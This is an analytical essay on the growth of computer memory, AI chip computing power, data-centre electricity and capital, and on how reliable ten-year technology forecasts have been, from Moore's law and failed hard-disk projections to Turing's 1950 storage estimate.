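AI companies got far more memory in total, even as ordinary buyers got less for their money. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the combined bandwidth of the HBM shipped with AI chips grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, or tenfold every 18 to 20 months. Epoch multiplied the number of each chip model that five large designers shipped by that model's bandwidth. Nvidia reports sales of its H100 and H200 together, so Epoch had to estimate the mix. The total includes chips that buyers have not yet installed.

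Memory makers can produce more HBM while producing less memory overall. Suppose their factories could make 100 units of ordinary DRAM, and a unit of HBM uses three times as much capacity, in line with its cost. If 10% of capacity goes to HBM, they make 90 units of ordinary DRAM and 3.3 of HBM. If the share rises to 30%, they make 70 and 10. HBM output triples, but ordinary output falls 22% and total output falls 14%. The price of ordinary memory can then rise by much more than 22%, because PC and phone makers already install about the minimum that users expect and cannot easily use less.

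Shifting production from other DRAM to HBM can increase HBM output only so far. Micron put the HBM market at $35 billion in 2025, and TrendForce's figures imply total DRAM sales of about $154 billion that year. HBM already accounted for about 23% of DRAM sales, so another fourfold increase from reallocation alone would take up nearly all of them. After that, HBM can grow only as fast as factories add wafers and fit more bits on each one.

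In March 2026 Epoch AI concluded that HBM and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors had already been the main limits on AI chip output. It reported that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had used over 90% of the world's HBM (by value) and over 90% of this packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers.

The shares alone are weak evidence, because almost nobody except AI chip designers buys HBM, so they would take most of it even in a glut. Part of the increase came from American export controls, which removed Chinese buyers from the market. Stronger evidence is that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the packaging shortage came first, in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by the HBM shortage, which Epoch expects to last through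 2027. Epoch also found that HBM's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, before the large increases in HBM's contract price.

### Ten times as much memory per dollar by 2036

At $675 for 32 gigabytes, memory costs about $21 a gigabyte. For a dollar to buy ten times as much memory by late 2036, the price would have to fall to $2.10 a gigabyte in today's money, or by a steady 20.6% a year. If prices are 20% higher at the end of 2027, which is within TrendForce's range, they would then have to fall 24% a year for nine years. If they stay flat until the end of 2030, they would have to fall 32% a year after that.

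These rates are higher than the 15% a year of the 2010s, but most of the tenfold gain would only reverse the shortage, because $2.10 is just 30% below the roughly $3 that a gigabyte of DDR5 cost in mid-2025.

| Price path | Price per gigabyte, late 2036 | Memory per dollar, compared with late 2026 | Compared with mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 15% a year from now | $4.15 | 5 times | 0.7 times |
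| Falls 20.6% a year from now | $2.10 | 10 times | 1.4 times |
| Drops to $6 by the end of 2029, then falls 15% a year | $1.90 | 11 times | 1.6 times |
| Drops to $3 by the end of 2029, then falls 15% a year | $0.96 | 22 times | 3 times |

A sharp drop in DRAM prices is quite possible. TechInsights estimates that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron will together earn about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, so prices are far above costs. SemiAnalysis points out that once a maker has paid for a factory, it does better to keep running it as long as sales cover the cash costs. A surplus can therefore push prices down quickly. TechInsights expects margins to settle above those of earlier cycles, so in the third path the drop stops at twice the old price.

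The starting price also matters. The $675 is an average, while the $3 comes from some of the cheaper kits of 2025. For a tenfold gain within a decade from $21, the price would have to return to $3 by about autumn 2034 and then fall 15% a year. From the $12 of the cheapest kits in August 2026, it would have to return to $3 by about spring 2031. Both dates allow time for new factories to open, so a tenfold gain from the inflated prices of 2026 is more likely than not.

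A tenfold gain over mid-2025 is much less likely. The price of a gigabyte would have to fall about 35% a year, from $21 today to $0.30 in 2036. DRAM prices fell that fast on average from 1957 to 2018, but they have not sustained that pace since 2010. If each of the next five process generations fits 30% more bits on a wafer, a wafer would hold only 3.7 times as many bits as it does now.

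## Computing power and the stock of AI chips

Processors have improved much faster than the memory that supplies them with data. The best-known description of their progress is Moore's law, which concerns how many components fit on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled every year, and he predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Doubling every year gives a tenfold increase in 3.3 years, and doubling every two years gives one in 6.6.

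### Moore's law and the cost of a calculation

For decades, smaller transistors also made chips faster without making them hotter. The power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches each second. When engineers shrank every dimension to 0.7 of its former length, C and V also fell to 0.7, and the transistor could switch 1.4 times as often. Its power fell to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, and so did its area. From about 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because the transistors would have leaked too much current. With V fixed, the same shrink packs the same power into half the area. Makers therefore stopped raising switching speeds and used the extra transistors to do more operations at once, as graphics processors already did.

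The doubling of components slowed too. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said each doubling was taking closer to two and a half years, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes 8.3 years. I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows* quotes an analyst's estimate that computing power per unit of chip area rises about 80-fold between the 28-nanometre process of 2011 and TSMC's new A16 process. Doubling every two years would have given about 180-fold over those 15 years. Joining several pieces of silicon with advanced packaging raises the gain to about 320-fold.

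In 2007 the economist William Nordhaus published a series on the cost of computing that goes back to clerks calculating by hand in the nineteenth century. He found that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Nearly all of that improvement came after about 1940, which works out to a tenfold gain about every five years. The capacity of the world's general-purpose computers grew at about the same rate from 1986 to 2007. Progress on cost then slowed, and in 2017 AI Impacts found that the cheapest arithmetic was getting ten times cheaper only every 10 to 16 years.

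AI chips have restored the older pace of improvement, at least for AI. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, with its GB300 of 2025. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Performance per dollar therefore grew 49% a year, a rate that gives a tenfold increase in 5.7 years. Part of the gain came from circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, an operation that makes up most of a neural network's work but is little used in programs such as spreadsheets.

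### Growth rates in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, lists current growth rates for chip sales, computing power per dollar, and the computation used to train the largest language models.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Performance per dollar of those chips, since 2023 | 1.49 | 5.8 |
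| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 1.4 |

All three are well above the growth factor of 1.26 a year needed for a tenfold increase in a decade. The first measures sales, as disk shipments do, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed base eventually grows at the same rate. Chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach 200 million in mid-2028.

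Training compute has grown fastest because developers have used better chips, more of them, and for longer. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar, this implies that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4- to 6-fold a year, or a tenfold increase every 1.3 to 1.7 years.

The computing used in the largest training runs doubles every year relative to chip sales, so these runs take a growing share of the world's chips, and that share can't grow forever. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so 20 million of them running at a third of their peak would do 4 × 10²⁹ in a year. Grok 4 needed about a thousandth of that capacity, and after ten doublings of that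 share, a single run would need all of it.

The squeeze will probably come sooner, because no developer has all the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the supply.

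### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip designers rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it takes the computing revenue reported each quarter and uses what managers told investors to split it among chip models. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia had about $11 billion of revenue from its Blackwell generation. At $33,000 to $42,000 a chip, that is between 260,000 and 330,000 chips.

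Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom. The estimate for TPUs starts from Broadcom's AI revenue, with the price calculated as component costs plus Broadcom's profit margin. The figures for Amazon are based mainly on one disclosure by the company, and those for Huawei on outside analysts.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the method underestimates the computing power shipped by the equivalent of about 0.9 million H100s, or roughly 5% of the world total at the time. Estimates for other companies are less certain. For a single chip model in a single quarter, the upper end of most 90% ranges is about twice the lower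 end.

Epoch AI adds up different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of eight-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 can do 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5, and an A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, as 0.3.

Peak arithmetic speed only roughly measures how much useful work chips can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has a newer index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its eight-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understate the growth in capacity for this kind of work.

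The count also includes chips that have been sold but not yet switched on. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six. The count does not subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference so far because most of the chips are new.

### Why the estimate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI chip capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At that time, Epoch AI estimated that capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. By the autumn, the estimate had fallen to 2.5-fold a year, below that range.

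The two estimates cover different periods. The January figure is a single trend line through quarterly sales since 2022, including 2023, when the release of ChatGPT set off a rush for the H100 and sales grew about sixfold. The later figure starts in 2024. One year of sixfold growth and two of 2.5-fold growth average out to

(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) = 3.3 times a year,

so the estimates agree. The early data cover only Nvidia and Google, but the other designers sold too little in those years to change the trend much.

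Growth of 2.5-fold a year looks normal over a longer period, with 2023 as the exception. In an older series from Epoch AI, the computing power of all Nvidia's chips grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019.

Growth may have slowed further during 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some evidence of this but say it is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Quarterly figures also vary widely. Broadcom's TPU shipments, for example, doubled in a single quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents.

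### Better chips, more chips and more money

Most of the recent growth in computing power came from more powerful chips. The quarterly sales that Epoch AI tabulated in January 2026 add up to 2.25 million chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million a year later, an increase of only 20%. The average chip was 2.4 times as powerful, so the total computing power sold rose 2.9-fold. Some of the gain per chip came from using more silicon. A Blackwell chip is two large pieces of silicon in one package, so the amount of silicon sold grew faster than the number of chips.

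Computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, while the amount of it a dollar buys grew 1.49-fold a year. Spending must therefore have grown by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68, or about 68% a year. This fits well with investment by the largest cloud companies, which has grown about 70% a year.

The 49% figure for performance per dollar is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 36% to 66%, or a tenfold time of 4.5 to 7.5 years. Nearly all of the gain came when buyers switched to Blackwell. Performance per dollar had risen only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. Google's and Amazon's chips also look cheap in these figures because they are counted at what the companies pay their suppliers, with no markup added. In May, Epoch AI gave a historical rate of about 30% a year, which would make the tenfold time 8.8 years.

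The data end in 2025, before the steepest rise in memory prices. A Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If memory accounts for 63% of that, the average for AI chips in late 2025, tripling the price of memory would add about $8,000. If the seller passed this on without a markup, the chip's price of roughly $37,000 would rise by about a fifth, which would offset about half a year of progress at 49% a year.

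### Ten years at 2.5 times a year

If the computing power sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would rise about 9,500-fold in ten years. Performance per dollar would rise 54-fold over the same period if it kept improving by 49% a year, so spending would have to rise about 177-fold. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and a 177-fold increase would take it above the world's entire current output.

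The trend therefore has to slow well before 2036. If AI investment levelled off at 5% of world output, which would be a very large share, sales would grow roughly 270-fold over the decade.

A single tenfold increase is much easier to reach, because it doesn't require any growth in spending. Suppose that the 20 million H100-equivalents of 2025 grew 2.6-fold in 2026, to 52 million, and that every chip lasts five years. The table shows how much larger the installed base would be at the end of 2036 than at the end of 2026.

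| Growth in performance per dollar | Spending stays at its 2026 level | Spending halves in 2027 and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 9.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 30% a year | 27 times | 13 times |
| 49% a year | 87 times | 44 times |

The slowest rate in the table is about the same as the bottom of the range AI Impacts found in 2017. Even at that rate, flat spending would produce almost a tenfold increase, because more than 60% of the installed base would have been sold in 2026 alone, and repeating that year's purchases would enlarge it considerably. Growth would fall short of tenfold only if there were a long slump in spending together with much slower technical progress, or some physical obstacle.

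### Electricity

Power is the most obvious physical obstacle. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 1.1 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overheads, down from about 2 kilowatts in 2023. At 1.1 kilowatts each, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would need 22 gigawatts, and a tenfold increase to 200 million would raise that to about 220 gigawatts.

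If efficiency keeps improving as fast as it did at OpenAI, 200 million H100-equivalents would need around 107 gigawatts in mid-2028. The world would have to build about 85 gigawatts of new capacity in two and a half years, which is a lot but not absurd. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so many of the sites for 2028 must already be under way. Sites with a large grid connection and the necessary permits are scarce, and developers can't quickly create more.

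Electricity is much less of a problem over a full decade. Between the A100 of 2020 and the B300 of 2025, the power needed for a given amount of eight-bit arithmetic fell by more than half, an efficiency gain of 18% a year. At that rate, ten times as much computing in 2036 would take only about twice as much electricity as in 2026.

### Capital

Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centre can cost as much as $50 billion, including chips. An Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. At those rates, building 85 gigawatts by mid-2028 would cost between $2.7 trillion and $4.3 trillion, or $1.1 trillion to $1.7 trillion a year.

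Epoch AI argues that investment on this scale is hard to accelerate. It already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction, and in June Epoch AI expected the spending of five large companies to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, total investment would have to more than double each year for their computing power to quadruple annually. Investment could grow that fast from $1 trillion only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

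This is a strong argument against four more tenfold increases, but it does little to rule out the first. At $50 billion a gigawatt, spending $1 trillion a year adds 20 gigawatts annually. If spending stayed at that level and efficiency kept improving as it has at OpenAI, the world would reach 200 million H100-equivalents in spring 2029, less than a year behind the trend.

It is harder to judge whether investors will keep supplying $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cites nearly $50 billion of debt raised for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use, under a plan announced when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided $34.5 billion for the chips alone. Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of that, and most of this backed debt pays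 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%.

According to The Information's summary of a panel with three companies that rent out AI chips, however, capital has become the main bottleneck. Such companies borrow heavily and have weaker credit than Google or Broadcom, so both accounts may be right about the borrowers they describe. One weakness of the guarantees is that Broadcom's own income depends on AI chips, so a slump that left Anthropic unable to pay would also hurt Broadcom, its guarantor.

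Investors have become more nervous since August. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Reuters reported worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Cloud companies can still spend their own cash when share prices fall, but it becomes harder to raise more, and managers come under pressure to cut back. Demand for the chips themselves shows little sign of weakening yet. Renting one cost about 30% more in May than at the start of the year, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

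### Export rules and factories

American export rules affect who gets the chips much more than how many the world makes. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China brought in about 15% of the company's sales while they were legal. Even if no other customer had bought the lost output, a 15% cut would delay growth of 2.5 times a year by about two months. The effect within China is severe. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the country's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

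Factory capacity is a tighter limit in the next year or two, mainly because of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging capacity has expanded quickly. Epoch AI cites estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Those estimates imply growth of about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Production of the processors themselves has more room to grow, because AI chips use only a small share of the most advanced wafers and their designers can outbid phone makers for more.

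The concentration of those factories is a greater danger than their size. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. A war or blockade there could stop most production of AI chips for years, and spending elsewhere would not quickly replace that production.

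## How well long extrapolations of technology trends have held

Ten-year projections for disks, flash, memory and chips all start from a past growth rate, which may not last. To measure how often such rates last, researchers fit a trend to the data available in an earlier year and compare the forecast with what happened next, a method called hindcasting. This prevents them from using later data to choose a formula.

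### Tests on dozens of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, aluminium, beer and solar panels. They had 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each one. For every possible starting year, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the cost in each later year.

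One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft in 1936.

The exercise gave 37,745 forecast errors across five formulas. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew in a roughly straight line:

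√|log₁₀(actual cost / forecast cost)| ≈ a + bT,

where T is the number of years ahead, a is between 0.16 and 0.19 depending on the formula, and b is between 0.024 and 0.028. Ten years ahead, the typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. Twenty years ahead, it was wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.7. A technology on course for a tenfold improvement in a decade might easily achieve only sixfold, or as much as seventeenfold.

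Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, so it doubles at regular intervals. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and their forecasts usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. The forecasts should diverge when production growth changes, but Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test this. Hard disks may be one, since shipments and price declines both slowed after about 2010. That fits Wright's law, although slower price declines could also have held back sales.

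### A trend with random shocks

A typical error doesn't give the odds of a tenfold increase. For that, a forecaster needs the whole range of likely outcomes, which Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived from a simple model. If y is the natural logarithm of a quantity, then each year

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly growth and nₜ is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The shocks are permanent. After a bad year, growth is expected to return to its average rate, but the quantity does not catch up with its old trend line.

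To forecast T years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average of the last m yearly changes and multiply it by T. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

- Future shocks accumulate. Each has a variance of s², so T of them have a variance of s²T.
- The average itself is uncertain. An average of m noisy years has a variance of s²/m. Multiplying the average by T multiplies its variance by T², which gives s²T²/m.

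Adding the two gives

variance of the forecast = s²(T + T²/m).

With ten years of data, both sources matter equally in a ten-year forecast. With more data, future shocks matter more.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only the last five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Farmer and Lafond added this correlation to the model and chose a strength of 0.63 to match the errors. A direct estimate from the cost data gave only 0.25.

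The test probably makes forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They used the complete series to decide which to drop, so they knew which technologies had kept improving, as a forecaster at the time would not have. Even for the remaining 53, forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress. Most of the data came from the database that Nagy's team had built, so the two studies are not independent.

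### The odds of a tenfold increase in storage

World storage grew 23% a year from 1986 to 2007, according to Hilbert and López's original paper. That gives 21 yearly changes, so m is 21. If s is 0.10, about two-thirds of years should have growth between 11% and 36%. The calculation for the next ten years then goes as follows:

1. The average logarithmic growth is ln 1.23 = 0.207 a year, or 2.07 over ten years. The middle forecast is therefore a 7.9-fold increase.
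2. A tenfold increase requires ln 10 = 2.30, which is 0.23 more.
3. The standard deviation of the forecast is 0.10 × √(10 + 100/21) = 0.38.
4. The target is 0.23 / 0.38, or about 0.61 standard deviations above the middle forecast. In a normal distribution, 27% of outcomes lie above that point.

The same model gives a 90% range of roughly 4-fold to 15-fold.

Hilbert and López did not publish yearly totals, so s has to be a guess. The differences in growth between the three seven-year periods they covered suggest an s of about 0.12, though three numbers are very little data. Hardware prices are noisier, and Farmer and Lafond's figures are 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. Total storage should be steadier than prices because it includes devices bought in earlier years.

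The table repeats the calculation for other values of s, and for disk and flash shipments at their growth rates from 2012 to 2025.

| | Growth per year | Years of data (m) | Chance of tenfold, s = 0.05 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk shipments | 12% | 13 | almost 0 | 0.3% | 8% |
| World storage | 23% | 21 | 11% | 27% | 38% |
| Flash shipments | 32% | 13 | 99% | 87% | 71% |

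More noise brings every chance closer to 50%. It raises the chance for disks, which would grow tenfold only in an unusually good decade, and lowers it for flash, which would fall short only in a bad one. Correlated shocks have a similar effect. With s at 0.10 and Farmer and Lafond's correlation of 0.63, the chances become 2% for disks, 33% for world storage and 80% for flash.

For world storage, the estimated chance of a tenfold increase within a decade depends more on the growth rate than on the noise. Hilbert's revised rate of 25.5% a year raises the chance from 27% to 47%. IDC's figures imply growth of only about 19% a year from 2020 to 2025, which lowers the chance to 15%, even though using only five years of data widens the range of outcomes.

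These percentages are rougher than they look because Farmer and Lafond tested their model on costs, while shipments and total storage are closer to production. Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production is more likely than costs to depart from steady exponential growth.

### When the trend itself changes

The model assumes that average growth never changes. That assumption failed for disk prices. According to DSHR's Blog (2016), the price decline slowed in 2010, before the floods in Thailand. By 2014, storing a byte on disk cost more than seven times what it would have if the old trend had continued from 2010.

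With Farmer and Lafond's noise figure for disks and about 20 years of data, the formula gives a 0.3% chance that prices would fall so far behind in four years. Allowing for correlated shocks raises this to 1.6%. Under the model, prices should still return to their old rate of decline after such a shock, starting from the new level. Instead, the slower decline has lasted more than a decade.

A forecaster can allow for such breaks by giving them a probability. If there is a one-in-four chance that growth in flash shipments drops to 12% a year at the start of the decade and stays there, the chance of a tenfold increase falls from 87% to about 65%. The one-in-four figure is arbitrary, but including this break changes the result more than raising s from 0.10 to 0.20.

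Some trends do hold. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. The test was fairly easy because it used 44 years of data to forecast only four.

Breaks in a trend can also speed progress up. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of energy costs against actual 2019 costs. Statistical models did better than experts, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) describes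 a review of 40 studies and 150 scenarios that also found cost projections for solar power, wind power and batteries too high. In computing, AI chips improved faster than the slow trend that AI Impacts had found in 2017.

Progress also comes in bursts, so a few years of data can give a misleading growth rate. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components to follow 29 measures of performance, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted an advance as substantial if the best products improved by more than about 26% from one observation to the next, which is also the yearly rate for a tenfold gain in a decade. Of the runs of substantial advances, 78% lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with a substantial advance, the first year supplied 79% of the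 total gain on average.

The bursts are hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong extended the study to 204 measures and added data on competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale, but this did not improve their forecasts. Bursts matter less over a decade because several good and bad years average out. When Farmer and Lafond simulated shocks with more extreme values, most of the extra error was in short forecasts.

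Use of a technology must also level off eventually, usually along an S-shaped curve. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, tested S-curve forecasts on 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual level, even when made decades ahead, with use at only 5% of its final level. But all 120 are mature technologies, so the sample leaves out any that failed early. Forecasts for a single technology can still be very uncertain. For example, the 90% range for solar power in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

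Fitting an S-curve instead of an exponential to the world's installed storage can make a forecast too low. Wagenvoort (2026) shows in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that standard fitting methods tend to underestimate the ceiling, sometimes even after the technology has completed 30% of its growth. A forecaster who used these methods on recent storage data could easily mistake a temporary slowdown for the approach to a limit.

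### Three disk forecasts

*After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009) compared hard disks with the technologies that might replace them by 2020. It assumed that disk density would grow about 40% a year, which would multiply it by 40 in eleven years. According to The Register (2014), Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of Seagate, expected a 2.5-inch drive with two platters to hold more than 40 terabytes by 2020.

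According to IBM's figures, density rose only about 3.4-fold between 2009 and 2020, so the projection was too high by a factor of about 12. It was already clearly failing in 2014, when The Register reported that most 2.5-inch drives stored 500 gigabytes per platter. Reaching the projected 20 terabytes per platter by 2020 would have required growth of about 85% a year from then on.

The 40% rate was a common assumption at Seagate. Kryder (2006) used it in a set of slides, and Anderson (2009) used it in *Hard Drive Directions*, a company presentation. Both also identified the main obstacle. They expected perpendicular recording, the method then coming into use, to reach its limit at 0.5 to 1 terabit per square inch, after which disks would need HAMR or patterned media. The best disks reached about 1.1 terabits per square inch in 2016, but neither replacement was ready. As late as 2013, Seagate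 was projecting HAMR drives for 2014 and Western Digital for 2016, according to DSHR's Blog (2013). High-volume production of HAMR drives began about ten years after Seagate's date. Kryder's estimate of the limit was close, but he wrongly assumed that the next technology would arrive in time to keep growth at 40%.

The disk industry lowered its assumed rate of density growth, but the new rate was still too high. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) describes an industry consortium's prediction that drive capacity would grow tenfold within about a decade. The consortium assumed that density would grow 30% a year and reach 10 terabits per square inch in 2025. The best disk that year reached 2.13 terabits per square inch.

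Seagate's 2021 roadmap was much more accurate. It projected a drive of about 50 terabytes in 2026 and one of 100 terabytes in 2030, with density growing 20% a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate*. The company was then shipping 20-terabyte drives to selected customers, so reaching 50 terabytes by 2026 required capacity to grow 20% a year. The largest drive on sale in 2026 holds 44 terabytes, 12% below the target, so capacity grew 17% a year.

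| Forecast | Growth assumed per year | Forecast | Outcome | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryder and Kim, 2009 | 40% | density up 40-fold by 2020 | about 3.4-fold | 12 |
| Industry consortium, 2014 | 30% | 10 terabits per square inch in 2025 | 2.13 terabits | 4.7 |
| Seagate, 2021 | 20% | 50-terabyte drive in 2026 | 44 terabytes | 1.1 |

Seagate had an advantage over Kryder and Kim in 2021 because it was looking only five years ahead and had already demonstrated disk surfaces dense enough for a 40-terabyte drive, while they were relying on technology that was still far from production. Even so, if growth fell short by the same small amount each year for ten years, the forecast would be about 29% too high. On Seagate's current roadmap, the 50-terabyte drive is two years late and the 100-terabyte drive is more than a year late.

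## Turing's 1950 forecast from storage capacity

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years people could program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits to hold a typed conversation well enough to fool many questioners. He got the hardware about right. A forecast of machine intelligence based on hardware can fail because the hardware grows faster or slower than expected, as disk density did, or because the forecaster misjudges how much hardware an intelligent program needs.

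In what Turing called the imitation game, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and then says which is the person. Turing expected that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of answering correctly after five minutes, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### How Turing arrived at a billion bits

Turing began with estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the lower values and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, while most of the rest probably held visual memories. He would therefore be surprised if the imitation game required more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind questioner. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

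He considered a store of 10⁷ bits practicable with the techniques of 1950. Storage therefore had to grow by a factor of 100 in fifty years:

100^(1/50) − 1 = 0.096, or 9.6% a year.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing forecast computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits in about fifty years, and he thought 10⁷ bits was already practicable. Growth from 10⁷ to 10⁹ bits over fifty years is a tenfold increase every 25 years. The computer then working at Manchester held only about 165,000 bits. Growth from that capacity to 10⁹ bits over the same fifty years is about 6,000-fold, or 19% a year, still well below the 25.9% a year needed for a tenfold increase in a decade.

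Turing thought that faster machines were probably unnecessary, because electronic parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells. The main problem was writing the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. At about 333 working days a year, that comes to

60 × 1,000 × 333 × 50 ≈ 10⁹ digits,

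so he was assuming that people would fill the whole store by hand. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments.

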